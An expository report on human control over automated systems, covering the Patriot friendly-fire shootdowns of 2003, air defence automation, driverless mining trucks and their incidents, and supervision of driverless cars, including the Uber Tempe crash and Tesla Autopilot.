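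The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings. The Patriot software based its definition of an anti-radiation missile on missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have, and the definition was broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew contacted battalion headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

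Scharre (2016) reports in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the battery was in semi-automatic mode. The ministry's summary is consistent with this, since it describes the crew launching the missile, so a person did consent to the launch. Bode and Watts quote a description of the officer who made the decision as a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. The Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and its own investigators later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

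The lieutenant could have changed the outcome. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had little independent information to check the symbol on the screen against, and their training gave them no reason to wait. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that they had followed their procedures and rules of engagement and were not negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That finding is reasonable but worrying, because a crew could follow every rule and add almost no judgement of its own to the software's classification.

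### The F-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders put launchers on standby. The batteries could remain in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley believes the commanders wanted a second look before each engagement. Putting launchers on standby in effect restored the consent rule, but the action that gave consent was called "ready", which normally means something short of firing.

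On 2 April a Patriot system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later blamed electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, the officer running the engagement, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director meant only to prepare the launchers. He either did not know that the batteries under him were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. As soon as a launcher became ready, the system fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor turned on its own seeker, detected a US Navy F/A-18 and hit it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

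Central Command's published summary gives a different account, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In it, two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile, each report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that the inquiry found breaches of standard launch procedure, which fits poorly with Hawley's view that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

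The two versions disagree about whether the first track was White's aircraft or a phantom, but they may disagree less about the order. If "bring your launchers to ready" amounted to an order to fire, an official summarising the event could honestly write that the command centre had ordered a launch. Hawley led the Army laboratory's later study of the losses and gives much more detail, so his account of the mechanism seems better. However, he published it fourteen years afterwards, and the Army had ignored his warnings. An outside investigator with only the official summary would have recorded a deliberate human decision to fire and probably not investigated further.

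### What an observer could have seen

Several warning signs existed before the war, though different people held them.

| Sign | Who could have seen it | Its weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Routine use of automatic mode, against the original guidance | Crews, commanders and military inspectors | The Tornado crew had to approve the shot and still made the mistake |
| Less training and less experienced crews | Army training and personnel staff | The crews met the official standard |
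| Near misses in 1991, and IFF failures in exercises | Crews, testers and exercise staff | The 1991 reports were anecdotal, and no aircraft was lost |
| Hawley's 1992 paper | The developers and trainers he approached | It was unpublished, and such research predicts kinds of error better than their timing |
| An undefined requirement for "positive human control" | Anyone who read the rules | It showed that control could be nominal, not that it was |

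The IFF failures were probably the hardest to excuse. Scharre quotes the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, which found that IFF had performed poorly in many exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

An inspector would have learned more from the content of the training than from the number of hours. According to Hawley, the Army focused on certifying crews and used rote drills as its measure of success. A crew could pass by completing the right steps in the right order, which a person can do without doubting the screen. Certification therefore tested much the same behaviour that failed in March 2003. It would have been a better test if it had included cases in which the software was wrong.

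The legal requirement was equally easy to satisfy. Since 1987, US law has allowed missile defences of this kind to use lethal force only by "affirmative human decision", as Bode and Watts point out, but it does not define the phrase. Hawley found that the similar military requirement for positive human control had little effect on how the Army built or operated Patriot. People confidently declared that requirement met when there was little more than "a warm body" at the console.

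It is unclear how much Hawley's 1992 paper predicted. An officer who had helped investigate the losses told him that it had predicted everything, but the version he published with his colleagues in 2005 already discusses the 2003 war, so readers cannot tell from it how specific the original was.

On 25 March, two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot's radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot took it for an enemy system and fired on the battery. A television reporter travelling with Patriot units described operators who could not tell whether the missiles on their screens were real. By then, pilots had stopped relying on the operators to protect them, and according to UPI (2003), White's last e-mail home named avoiding Patriots as one of his main concerns.

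An absence of accidents would have been weak evidence that the system was safe. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the invasion, and Patriots shot down two of them. If every sortie had carried the same risk, someone watching the first 10,000 would have had about a 61% chance of seeing no shootdowns. But Patriots engaged targets only eleven times, and two of those engagements, or 18%, brought down coalition aircraft. The 18% figure is more useful for judging human control because it includes only cases in which a person's intervention could have made a difference.

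### Twenty-eight systems

To find out whether Patriot was typical, Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are short-range systems that serve as a last line of defence for ships and bases, eleven protect a wider area, and six are designed to stop ballistic missiles. For each system, they recorded its history, users, upgrades and automated functions. Where they could, they also recorded two rough measures of how much the machine had taken over: the time from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode, and the number of targets it could handle at once.

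Several of the short-range systems reportedly respond in about six seconds. The Russian S-400, which covers a wider area, takes nine or ten and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts ask how anyone could deliberate at that speed, let alone call off an attack. In their view, the step-by-step shift from controlling the systems to supervising them left operators with a role that was both minimal and impossibly complex.

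Bode and Watts call their catalogue's entries "more indicative" than definite. The catalogue relies on public material, including manufacturers' advertising, and makers and ministries use the word "autonomous" differently. Armed forces keep many capabilities secret, and also the rules of engagement that determine whether crews use a given function. Bode and Watts chose some of the systems because those systems had shot down airliners, so the catalogue can't be used to estimate how often control fails.

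Another problem with the two measures is that they describe the machine and not the operator. A system that can respond in six seconds does not always have to. If a crew has a minute to respond, software that detects and sorts targets faster leaves them more of that minute to think. Some upgrades also give operators better information. The French Crotale system, for example, gained an infrared camera that lets them see what a radar contact is.

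Patriot only partly fits the pattern of a step-by-step loss of human control. Bode and Watts attribute the change to progressive software updates, whereas Hawley describes a "discontinuity" between the two modes, both of which existed in 1984. The gradual change was in the Army's habits. It first made an exception for Scuds, then used automatic mode routinely, and then shortened training. Human control did lose substance gradually, but a list of technical features would have missed much of the process.

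People can make fatal mistakes even when the machine is right, as the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 shows. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew told their captain that it was descending towards them. He fired about four minutes after it first appeared on radar. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, received the same radar data but had no Aegis system, and its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane. The comparison suggests that Aegis may have contributed to the mistake, but the Vincennes was also in a gunfight with Iranian boats. The crew already had authority over the decision to fire, so giving them more would not have saved the airliner.

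### When there is no time to ask

There is a serious case for automatic mode, and Hawley accepts much of it. A ballistic missile engagement is too fast and complex for a person to direct each step. In a saturation attack, when many missiles arrive together, an operator who insisted on approving every shot would let some through. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriots destroyed all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles they fired at in 2003, and Hawley and colleagues credit the automatic mode with successes of this kind.

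Whether a battery should fire by default depends on what its mistakes cost. Suppose time runs out before the operator has made up her mind. Let p be the probability that the track is a real missile, M the cost of letting a real one through, and F the cost of firing at something else. Holding fire costs p × M on average, and firing costs (1 − p) × F. Firing is the better default when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

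In 2003, on Hawley's account of the F-18, Patriots engaged ten tracks that the software had labelled as ballistic missiles, and nine were real. If such a track has a 90% chance of being real, firing by default makes sense as long as a missile that gets through does more than one-ninth as much harm as a mistaken shot. A missile heading for a crowded base would easily do that much. The remaining engagement was against a supposed anti-radiation missile, which turned out to be the Tornado. Ten cases and one case are very small samples, and the tracks that leave an operator undecided are more likely than average to be false. Still, the figures suggest that the sensible default differs by type of target, which is hard to arrange with a single all-or-nothing mode.

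The argument from speed also depends on the software having classified the track correctly. A crew has only seconds or a minute to decide because the screen shows a missile, and the crew most needs to check whether that is correct. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced a deadline only because the system had misclassified the aircraft. The case for firing by default is strong if a second, independent source can confirm that a missile exists, but much weaker if the urgency and the identification both come from the same doubtful track.

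The consent rule has its own drawbacks. After the second loss, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. Hawley thinks this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before controllers could approve a shot. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how many would have got through under the rule.

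A consent rule can also fail when the operator cannot reach the person who must consent, unless the operator is required to hold fire until he gets an answer. In January 2020 an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. According to the Iranian account that Bode and Watts relay, the operator tried to ask his superiors for permission but could not get through, had about ten seconds to decide, and fired.

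In the F-18 case, however, the Army's board of inquiry held that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch, and recommended formally reprimanding him for not doing so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. Central Command later announced that nobody would be disciplined.

The board was right that the director could have used an abort command. But to use it he had to realise within seconds that a missile had left the launcher, that his own order had sent it, and that the track he had believed a moment before was false. His control after the launch was close to nominal. He had real power before the launch, because the launchers would have stayed on standby if he had said nothing, but he did not accurately understand what his order would do. An inspector could have tested for this in peacetime by asking each person in the chain of command what would happen if they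 gave a particular order, or gave none.

### After the losses

The Army changed its procedures to increase oversight of each decision to fire. Trainers introduced scenarios like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the system's classifications. The British board recommended more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and how reliable it was. The head of the RAF's Strike Command, who reviewed the board's work, also asked for a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF check with controllers after every take-off.

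Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the losses. But a year later, Hawley said that training was not substantially longer, that crews still moved on before they became really proficient, and that operational tests still produced incidents like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley's assessment is more credible for that date because he had watched the system for longer and because test results are better evidence than a revised curriculum.

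Patriot still has an automatic mode. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American advocacy group ARI, lists it among the weapons that can select and engage targets without a human under defined conditions, and argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service. Patriot's history supports this argument only in part. Crews could not undo the mode's all-or-nothing design, but after Patriot entered service, the Army weakened human control by cutting training, and commanders strengthened it overnight by putting launchers on standby.

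Recent friendly-fire incidents show that it is still hard to call off an attack on a mistaken target. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after hours of defending its group against drones and missiles. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the Navy has since released a summary of its investigation. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the first clear warning outside the ship came from a legal officer elsewhere in the group, who noticed friendly markings on a contact that others were treating as a cruise missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." This information was spreading while the ship could still fire. Although the Gettysburg is not a Patriot battery, the incident is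 evidence against assuming that the person who can abort an attack will be the first to learn of a mistake.

Patriot was used in combat again in 2026, during the war with Iran. On 9 March an explosion in Bahrain injured 32 people, and both Bahrain and the United States blamed an Iranian drone. *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds* (Landay, Pell and Hartman, 2026) reports that academic researchers traced the explosion to an interceptor, probably from an American-operated Patriot. Outsiders could correct the official account of which weapon was involved, but finding out whether an operator had approved the shot or merely not stopped it would require the battery's own timestamped record of its mode and of each command.

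## Driverless trucks in mines

A mining truck can brake and wait, whereas a Reaper cannot stop in mid-air and a Patriot crew cannot delay an incoming missile. So mining companies could remove the driver without first working out everything a truck should do when nobody can reach it. They did so because mines are dangerous and a driverless truck keeps working through shift changes and meal breaks, not because of poor links or signal delay.

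### From loaders to fleets

The stages are clearest in underground loaders, which scoop up broken rock, carry it along a tunnel and tip it out. Operators first steered loaders by radio while standing within sight of them. This kept the operators out from under an unsupported roof but close to a heavy moving machine. Cameras later let them steer from a control room. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state's mine safety regulator, the Department of Mines and Petroleum, classes both arrangements as remote control. It calls a machine semi-autonomous if it does part of its task without direct human control. Typically, such a loader drives itself between the loading and dumping points, and the operator takes over to fill the bucket because each pile of broken rock is different.

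An operator who only fills buckets can look after several loaders, rather than the one that an operator can run while steering constantly. Surface trucks were easier to automate fully because they repeat the same routes on roads that the company controls.

The mining company Rio Tinto has been testing driverless trucks in the Pilbara, an iron-ore region of Western Australia, since December 2008, according to their manufacturer, Komatsu. In 2011 the two companies announced that at least 150 would be at work there by the end of 2015. But in early 2018 Rio Tinto still had just over 80 driverless trucks, about a fifth of its Pilbara fleet. BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*, which dates from about late 2024, gives more than 360, or 84% of the total. The research firm GlobalData counted only 305 in July 2025, according to Mining Technology, and neither source explains the difference.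 By 2026 the driverless share had passed 90%, according to Evans in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*.

The Roy Hill mine finished converting all 78 of its trucks to driverless operation in late 2025, and The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) reports that their total haulage has since passed 500 million tonnes. GlobalData's worldwide count of driverless mining trucks rose from 2,080 to 3,832 in the year to July 2025, mostly because of Chinese coal mines.

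Rio Tinto's trucks answer to an operations centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres from the mines, with roughly one controller for every 25 trucks. If a controller divided an hour equally among them, each truck would get 144 seconds. (How many machines one person can supervise depends on how often each needs attention and for how long.)

### How a truck finds its way and when it stops

Each truck uses GPS to follow courses that planners have already mapped. Supervisory software tracks the position, speed and direction of every vehicle in the autonomous zone. Screens in nearby vehicles show "permission lines", which mark the stretch of road each truck is about to take.

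Anyone driving into the zone must have a vehicle with high-accuracy GPS and log on to the system, and a controller confirms by radio that the vehicle is visible. The software then surrounds the vehicle with a virtual bubble, and trucks slow down or stop to keep clear of it. The trucks also have lasers and radar at the front and rear to detect obstacles the system isn't tracking, such as a rock that has fallen from another truck. The sensors sometimes cause unnecessary stops, and the BBC's reporter saw a couple of trucks halted by a rough road. Every vehicle has a red emergency button that can stop the system.

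If a truck loses its network connection, it stops. Under the 2015 code, a system should shut down to a safe condition when part of it fails. The truck needs only working brakes to do this, whereas a Reaper needs an up-to-date emergency route. Stopping halts production, but the truck doesn't have to make any decision that its operators would have wanted to make themselves.

A driverless truck must be physically able to stop, and other machines must avoid it once it has stopped. In March 2019, two driverless trucks lost traction on a wet road at BHP's Jimblebar mine and collided, one at 14 kilometres an hour and the other at 27, according to *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash*. A month earlier, a slow-moving driverless truck ran into a parked one at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine. *Not so autonomous* links that collision to a Wi-Fi outage, though Fortescue's chief executive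 denied that the company's haulage system had failed.

### The trucks that had not lost contact

Restarting may be the more common danger. *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), published by the same regulator under its later name, DMIRS, describes a near miss that began with a broken communications trailer.

Two driverless trucks stopped when a trailer providing wireless coverage failed. Staff believed that every vehicle in the area had lost its connection and that none of the trucks could resume by itself. They sent two operators to board the trucks and drive them out, and gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area.

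The two trucks were in fact still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact, and the software was maintaining a protective bubble around those vehicles. When someone deactivated the last of those vehicles, the bubble disappeared. The trucks resumed their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward, just as the operators were about to climb aboard. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

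Everything stopped as designed when communications were lost, so the loss itself caused no danger. The danger came from a false belief about why the trucks had stopped. They were in "exception mode", in which a truck waits only until the obstacle clears. Nobody had put them into the suspended mode, which would have held them. The difference between the modes resembles the one between consent and veto on a Patriot battery. The trucks moved because nothing was holding them back, without anyone telling them to go. As with the order to bring the launchers to ready, the person who removed the last bubble didn't know what the action would do.

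DMIRS found several contributing causes. The operators had not looked at the lights that show a truck's mode, and the trucks could not detect a person about to board. The network had little redundancy. Staff could override functions designed as critical safety controls, and earlier communications problems may have made people less alert to the hazard. The regulator told mines to define the states in which a person may approach a truck, and to make those states recognisable on the ground. It also asked for better training, more robust networks and a risk assessment wherever staff may override safety controls. It suggested that mines consider using remote control, the older technique, to move stranded trucks.

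At Queensland's Goonyella coal mine, a driverless truck hit an excavator that still had a person in the cab because no manufacturer had managed to automate loading. The chief inspector of coal mines told Australia's Mining Monthly that the equipment had no defects. His inspectorate advised mines to review how they restart after communications outages.

### An intersection that existed only in software

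WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes an earlier accident in which the network did not fail. On a night shift at an open-pit mine, a control room operator directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to park under an excavator. The intersection and the loop were in the control system, but nobody had marked them on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart realised too late where the truck was going and tried to swerve. The collision left the driver with minor injuries and badly damaged the truck.

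The truck detected the water cart but was travelling at about 40 kilometres an hour, or 11 metres a second, and could not stop in time. A controller watching a screen would have had no better chance of stopping it. The water cart had a display showing the truck's path, but its driver had not fully taken it in.

The regulator blamed poor change management, meaning that the mine had no adequate way of making sure that a new road in the software also existed in the pit. The 2015 code lists this mistake among the risks to plan for. The accident is also good evidence that the people in the control room had more than nominal control. Someone there released a route and someone else sent a truck down it, and those choices determined where the truck went, even though they were based on poor information about the pit.

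### The price of a stop

Rio Tinto estimated that in 2017 each driverless truck worked about 700 hours more than a conventional one, and that loading and hauling cost around 15% less. A truck that lost ten minutes a day to unnecessary stops would lose 61 hours a year, almost a tenth of the extra hours.

Mines can reduce stops without weakening anyone's control by building a better network, and the regulator wants them to. But engineers could also reduce stops by making the sensors less sensitive, shrinking the bubbles, or lengthening the time before a truck treats its link as lost. At 40 kilometres an hour, a truck that waits five more seconds travels another 55 metres without contact. Controllers could also clear exceptions without asking what caused them. Under the code, "restricted operational modes" may suit some non-critical faults, which presumably includes carrying on more slowly.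 Some of these changes would be sensible, because people learn to ignore halts when a truck halts for every bump.

None of these sources shows a mine loosening its stopping rules to save time, and DMIRS did not mention production pressure in the 2021 case. But mines have a clear incentive to loosen them, because lost tonnes appear in the day's figures and avoided collisions do not. Rasmussen thought this imbalance pushes organisations towards the edge of safe operation. A truck with a safe state has no technical need for more autonomy when it loses its link, but the mine still has a financial reason to add it.

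### What mines have to write down

The 2015 code, which the state government announced as the first of its kind in the world, asks for a good deal of paperwork:

- a risk register that gives the location of each autonomous area, the possible incidents and the controls against them
- a log of changes to the control system, its parameters and operating practices, with controls over who may make a change and when
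- test results that people can trace to a particular version of the system
- incidents, the action taken afterwards, and the system's performance over its life
- documented assessments of each worker's competence

The code uses "should" for most of this, which marks it as recommended practice. It uses "must" for competence assessments and for the plan that a company submits to the regulator for a new mine. A company that brings driverless machines to an existing mine should add them to its plan, because the code treats this as a substantial change. The change log is the most useful item here, because if a mine lengthened its time-out from two seconds to seven, an inspector could find out from a properly kept log.

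The code also sets out which incidents a mine must report. These include a truck failing to stop on command or starting to move before anyone has given the all-clear, but not a truck failing to start. This is sensible because a stopped truck is in its safe state, but it means the regulator may not learn how often trucks stop for lost links or how quickly people restart them. Stops could fall steadily because the network improved or because the rule for stopping was relaxed, and the incident reports would not show which.

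A bigger gap is that the code does not apply to remote operations centres. A company's plan must describe its central control room, but the guidance on safe operation was written for the mine, and the people supervising Rio Tinto's trucks work in Perth. The code dates from 2015, when far fewer trucks were driverless. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026), a newer code on mine traffic generally, requires mines to eliminate or reduce encounters between different kinds of vehicle, and between vehicles and pedestrians. It also warns that traffic documents do not reduce the danger by themselves. A court may treat an approved code as evidence of what a company should have known, so omissions from these codes matter too.

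### From driver to controller

According to Rio Tinto, Katie Hill worked in hotels, then drove machines in the Pilbara for a couple of years before becoming a pit controller in Perth. She manages several trucks at a time and talks constantly with the mine supervisor, operators and schedulers. "When things happen in the pit they tend to happen all at once," she says. Jess Cowie, a former driller who now directs driverless drills, told the BBC that she does much the same work as before but no longer has to put up with dust and noise or leave her family.

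The company chose these people to speak, but their descriptions of the work are consistent. Controllers manage zones, permissions and exceptions, and nobody claims that they drive. Rio Tinto announced the change in 2011 and describes its trucks as having a supervisory system and a central controller "rather than a driver". This differs from the Patriot units, where the Army kept declaring that it had positive human control while that control was disappearing in practice. Mine controllers have almost no power over an individual swerve or emergency stop, but those aren't part of their job, so it would be wrong to call the whole role nominal.

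Human control could become nominal in narrower ways. After the two collisions of early 2019, the regulator told Fully Loaded, a trucking magazine, that control room operators had to make sound decisions and that verifying local conditions was critical. A controller in Perth has the authority to close a slippery road, but she cannot feel the surface and has no reason to act unless someone at the mine tells her about it. Robin Burgess-Limerick, a University of Queensland professor who has analysed incidents that mines reported to regulators, told the BBC that the screens are poorly designed in places, that the workload can become overwhelming, and that people near the trucks sometimes rely too much on the trucks to stop.

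The companies have a good case, based mainly on safety. At Jimblebar, incidents involving haul trucks fell from 590 to 51 per million hours over the four years around the introduction of driverless trucks, according to the Holmes Safety Association's *Machine Situational Awareness*. The figures come from one mine that counted its own incidents, and other things may have changed there in the same years, but it is hard to attribute a 91% fall to these factors alone. The fall shows that the arrangement as a whole was safer, but not how much the controllers contributed.

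Shane Roulstone, who coordinates an alliance representing Pilbara mineworkers, praised Rio Tinto to the BBC for the procedures it has developed around automated vehicles. He also pointed to an accident in May 2024, when a driverless train ran into the back of a broken-down train and the workers repairing it got clear in time. OHS Career's *Rio reviewing driverless derailment* appears to describe the same crash. It reports the company's statement that nobody was in the immediate vicinity, but also the Mining and Energy Union's claim that five people were working further down the line and its accusation that Rio Tinto was playing down the risk.

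They also differ over jobs. Rio Tinto says that nobody has lost a job to automation, because drivers have become controllers or moved to other equipment. Roulstone expects job losses eventually, as places to move people run out. Evans reports that some employees at Newmont's Boddington gold mine left rather than retrain.

The loss of driving jobs also affects people's ability to control the trucks. Hill learned what a pit is like by working in one, and Bainbridge's warning about operators who take over an automated plant without ever having run it by hand applies to whoever replaces her. Rio Tinto has described gamers as good candidates for its remote rock-breaking jobs. Sharon Parker, who studies technology and work at Australia's Future of Work Institute, compares the problem to pilots forgetting how to fly, which airlines now address by requiring a minimum of manual flying and simulator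 time. A mine could require the same of its controllers, but more than nine in ten of Rio Tinto's Pilbara trucks are already driverless, which leaves few for controllers to practise on.

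## From driver assistance to driverless taxis

A mining company owns its roads and can require every vehicle on them to carry a tracker, but a taxi has to share public roads with people who have not agreed to carry one. Stopping is also a less reliable safe state for a taxi than for a mining truck, because a car that stops in a motorway lane endangers the people behind it. Developers of driverless cars therefore began with a person in the driving seat, and two American companies, Tesla and Waymo, have removed that person in different ways.

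### Two routes to an empty driving seat

Tesla first offered automation to car owners. In October 2015 it sent them a software update with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane and is part of a driver-assistance package called Autopilot. It later sold a more capable package, Full Self-Driving, that also handles city streets. Both are forms of supervised autonomy in which the supervisor is an untrained owner. As updates make errors rarer, the owner's formal duties stay the same but become harder to keep up. In June 2025 Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin, Texas, with an employee aboard each car as a safety monitor. It began removing the monitors from some cars in early 2026.

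Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, tried driver assistance before Tesla did. In 2013 it lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways, on condition that they kept watching the road. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that some of them had napped, put on make-up or used their phones. The company gave up on driver assistance and worked on cars that would need no driver. Passengers never supervise these cars. Trained safety drivers do so during testing, and Waymo removes them one area at a time, beginning with suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona.

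In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) distinguish direct human control, such as the ability to override a machine, from indirect control, which rests on how far people can trust the machine's performance. Waymo replaces most direct control with indirect control at a known place and date, so a regulator can ask what evidence justified the change. A Tesla owner keeps direct control throughout but may gradually use it less, and nobody can put a date on that change.

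Both routes include a period when a person watches a machine that rarely fails. Bainbridge thought people were bad at this kind of monitoring, and professional drivers are also bad at it.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a wide street in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was taking much the same approach as Waymo, and the operator in the driving seat had completed at least three weeks of training. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the software classified the woman and what path it predicted she would take.

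| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path, and the car's response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
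| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |

The sensors detected her when she was more than 100 metres away. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object with no direction of travel. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's operators routinely encountered such people, and their training prepared them for it.

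Uber had also restricted the brakes. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software did nothing for one second, in case the hazard was a false alarm, and gave the operator no warning. The car covered about 19 metres in that second. If the car could then no longer avoid a crash within the software's braking limit, it slowed gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. Uber also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Engineers feared that the two sets of radar would interfere, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands.

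Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its own system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But in a British laboratory's track test with a dummy, the standard car also either avoided the collision or slowed significantly. After the crash Uber fixed the conflict by changing its radar frequency, and it left Volvo's system on.

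These choices left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. For 34% of the time the car was moving, a cabin camera recorded her looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She last looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log showed no activity. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The operator had real control at first, because she had a clear view, working pedals and enough time, but it had become nominal by the time she looked up.

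The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. The record supports giving the poor oversight considerable weight. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars. Supervisors rarely looked at the cabin videos, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. Uber also knew that operators broke its phone rule, having caught 18 of them doing so between April 2017 and February 2018.

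The safety driver's results gave Uber no reason for concern. She had completed the route 73 times under automation, had never received a reprimand, and had earned a performance award. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert that it was about to disengage, and she took over within three seconds. She responded well to that alarm, but Uber could not tell from this whether she would notice a failure that set off no alarm.

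### Keeping Tesla owners attentive

No supervisor reviews video of a private owner's driving. In an email quoted by Kahn and colleagues, Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, described testing Autopilot in the weeks before its first fatal US crash in 2016. He had become "so comfortable" that he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls. He clearly knew what the system could and couldn't do, so giving owners better information probably won't fully prevent inattention.

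The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, examined nearly a thousand crashes in which Autopilot features were reportedly in use. According to Kahn and colleagues, it found that foreseeable driver misuse apparently contributed to at least 13 fatal crashes, and that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Without the number of miles driven, the crash count can't show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving, but the finding about driver engagement doesn't depend on that comparison.

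In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars by sending them another software update. The update made the warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver switched Autosteer on, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Owners could ignore some of the new safety features. In April 2024 NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked.

NHTSA's later investigations concern how the software drives. In October 2024 the agency began examining Tesla's Full Self-Driving in about 2.4 million cars after crashes in glare, fog and dust. In October 2025 it opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that the software had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road. Opening an investigation is not a finding of fault. But if the software makes such an error without warning, even an attentive driver may have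 too little time to correct it, in which case more reminders to watch the road would not help.

Carmakers measure attention mainly with steering sensors and cabin cameras. A steering sensor detects the slight force of hands resting on the wheel, which some owners have imitated by hanging a weight there. It can't detect where the driver is looking. A cabin camera can, and it is harder to fool, although a driver may face the road while thinking about something else. Recordings from the Tempe crash show that the operator looked down seven times for at least three seconds in the three minutes before impact, so a camera-based alarm set to that limit would have sounded seven times. Uber had a camera in the car but no alarm. It later installed a system that alerts both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

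### Advice and remote driving

When nobody sits in the driving seat, the people still involved usually work remotely, in one of two jobs. A remote driver steers and brakes the car. A remote assistant supplies information or suggests a path when the software requests help, and the software decides whether to act on it. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies which of these jobs their staff did. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the reply from a company that runs driverless trucks, compares the company's remote assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. If nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the motorway.

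Waymo draws the same distinction in its letter. Its agents do not watch particular cars. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a request to a common pool of agents, and the next qualified agent answers within seconds, then returns to the pool. The requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a way around an obstacle, and the car can reject a suggestion. Waymo also has a tool that lets staff prompt a stranded car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but at the time of the letter it had never used the tool outside training.

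Tesla allows its remote staff to do more. According to its letter, they may take direct control as a last resort, starting when the car is stationary or nearly so, and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. With a quarter-second delay, a car at that speed moves a little over a metre before the operator sees it move, which is tolerable for getting a stuck car out of the way. At 45 miles an hour it would move five metres, which is a good reason for any company to leave ordinary driving to software on board.

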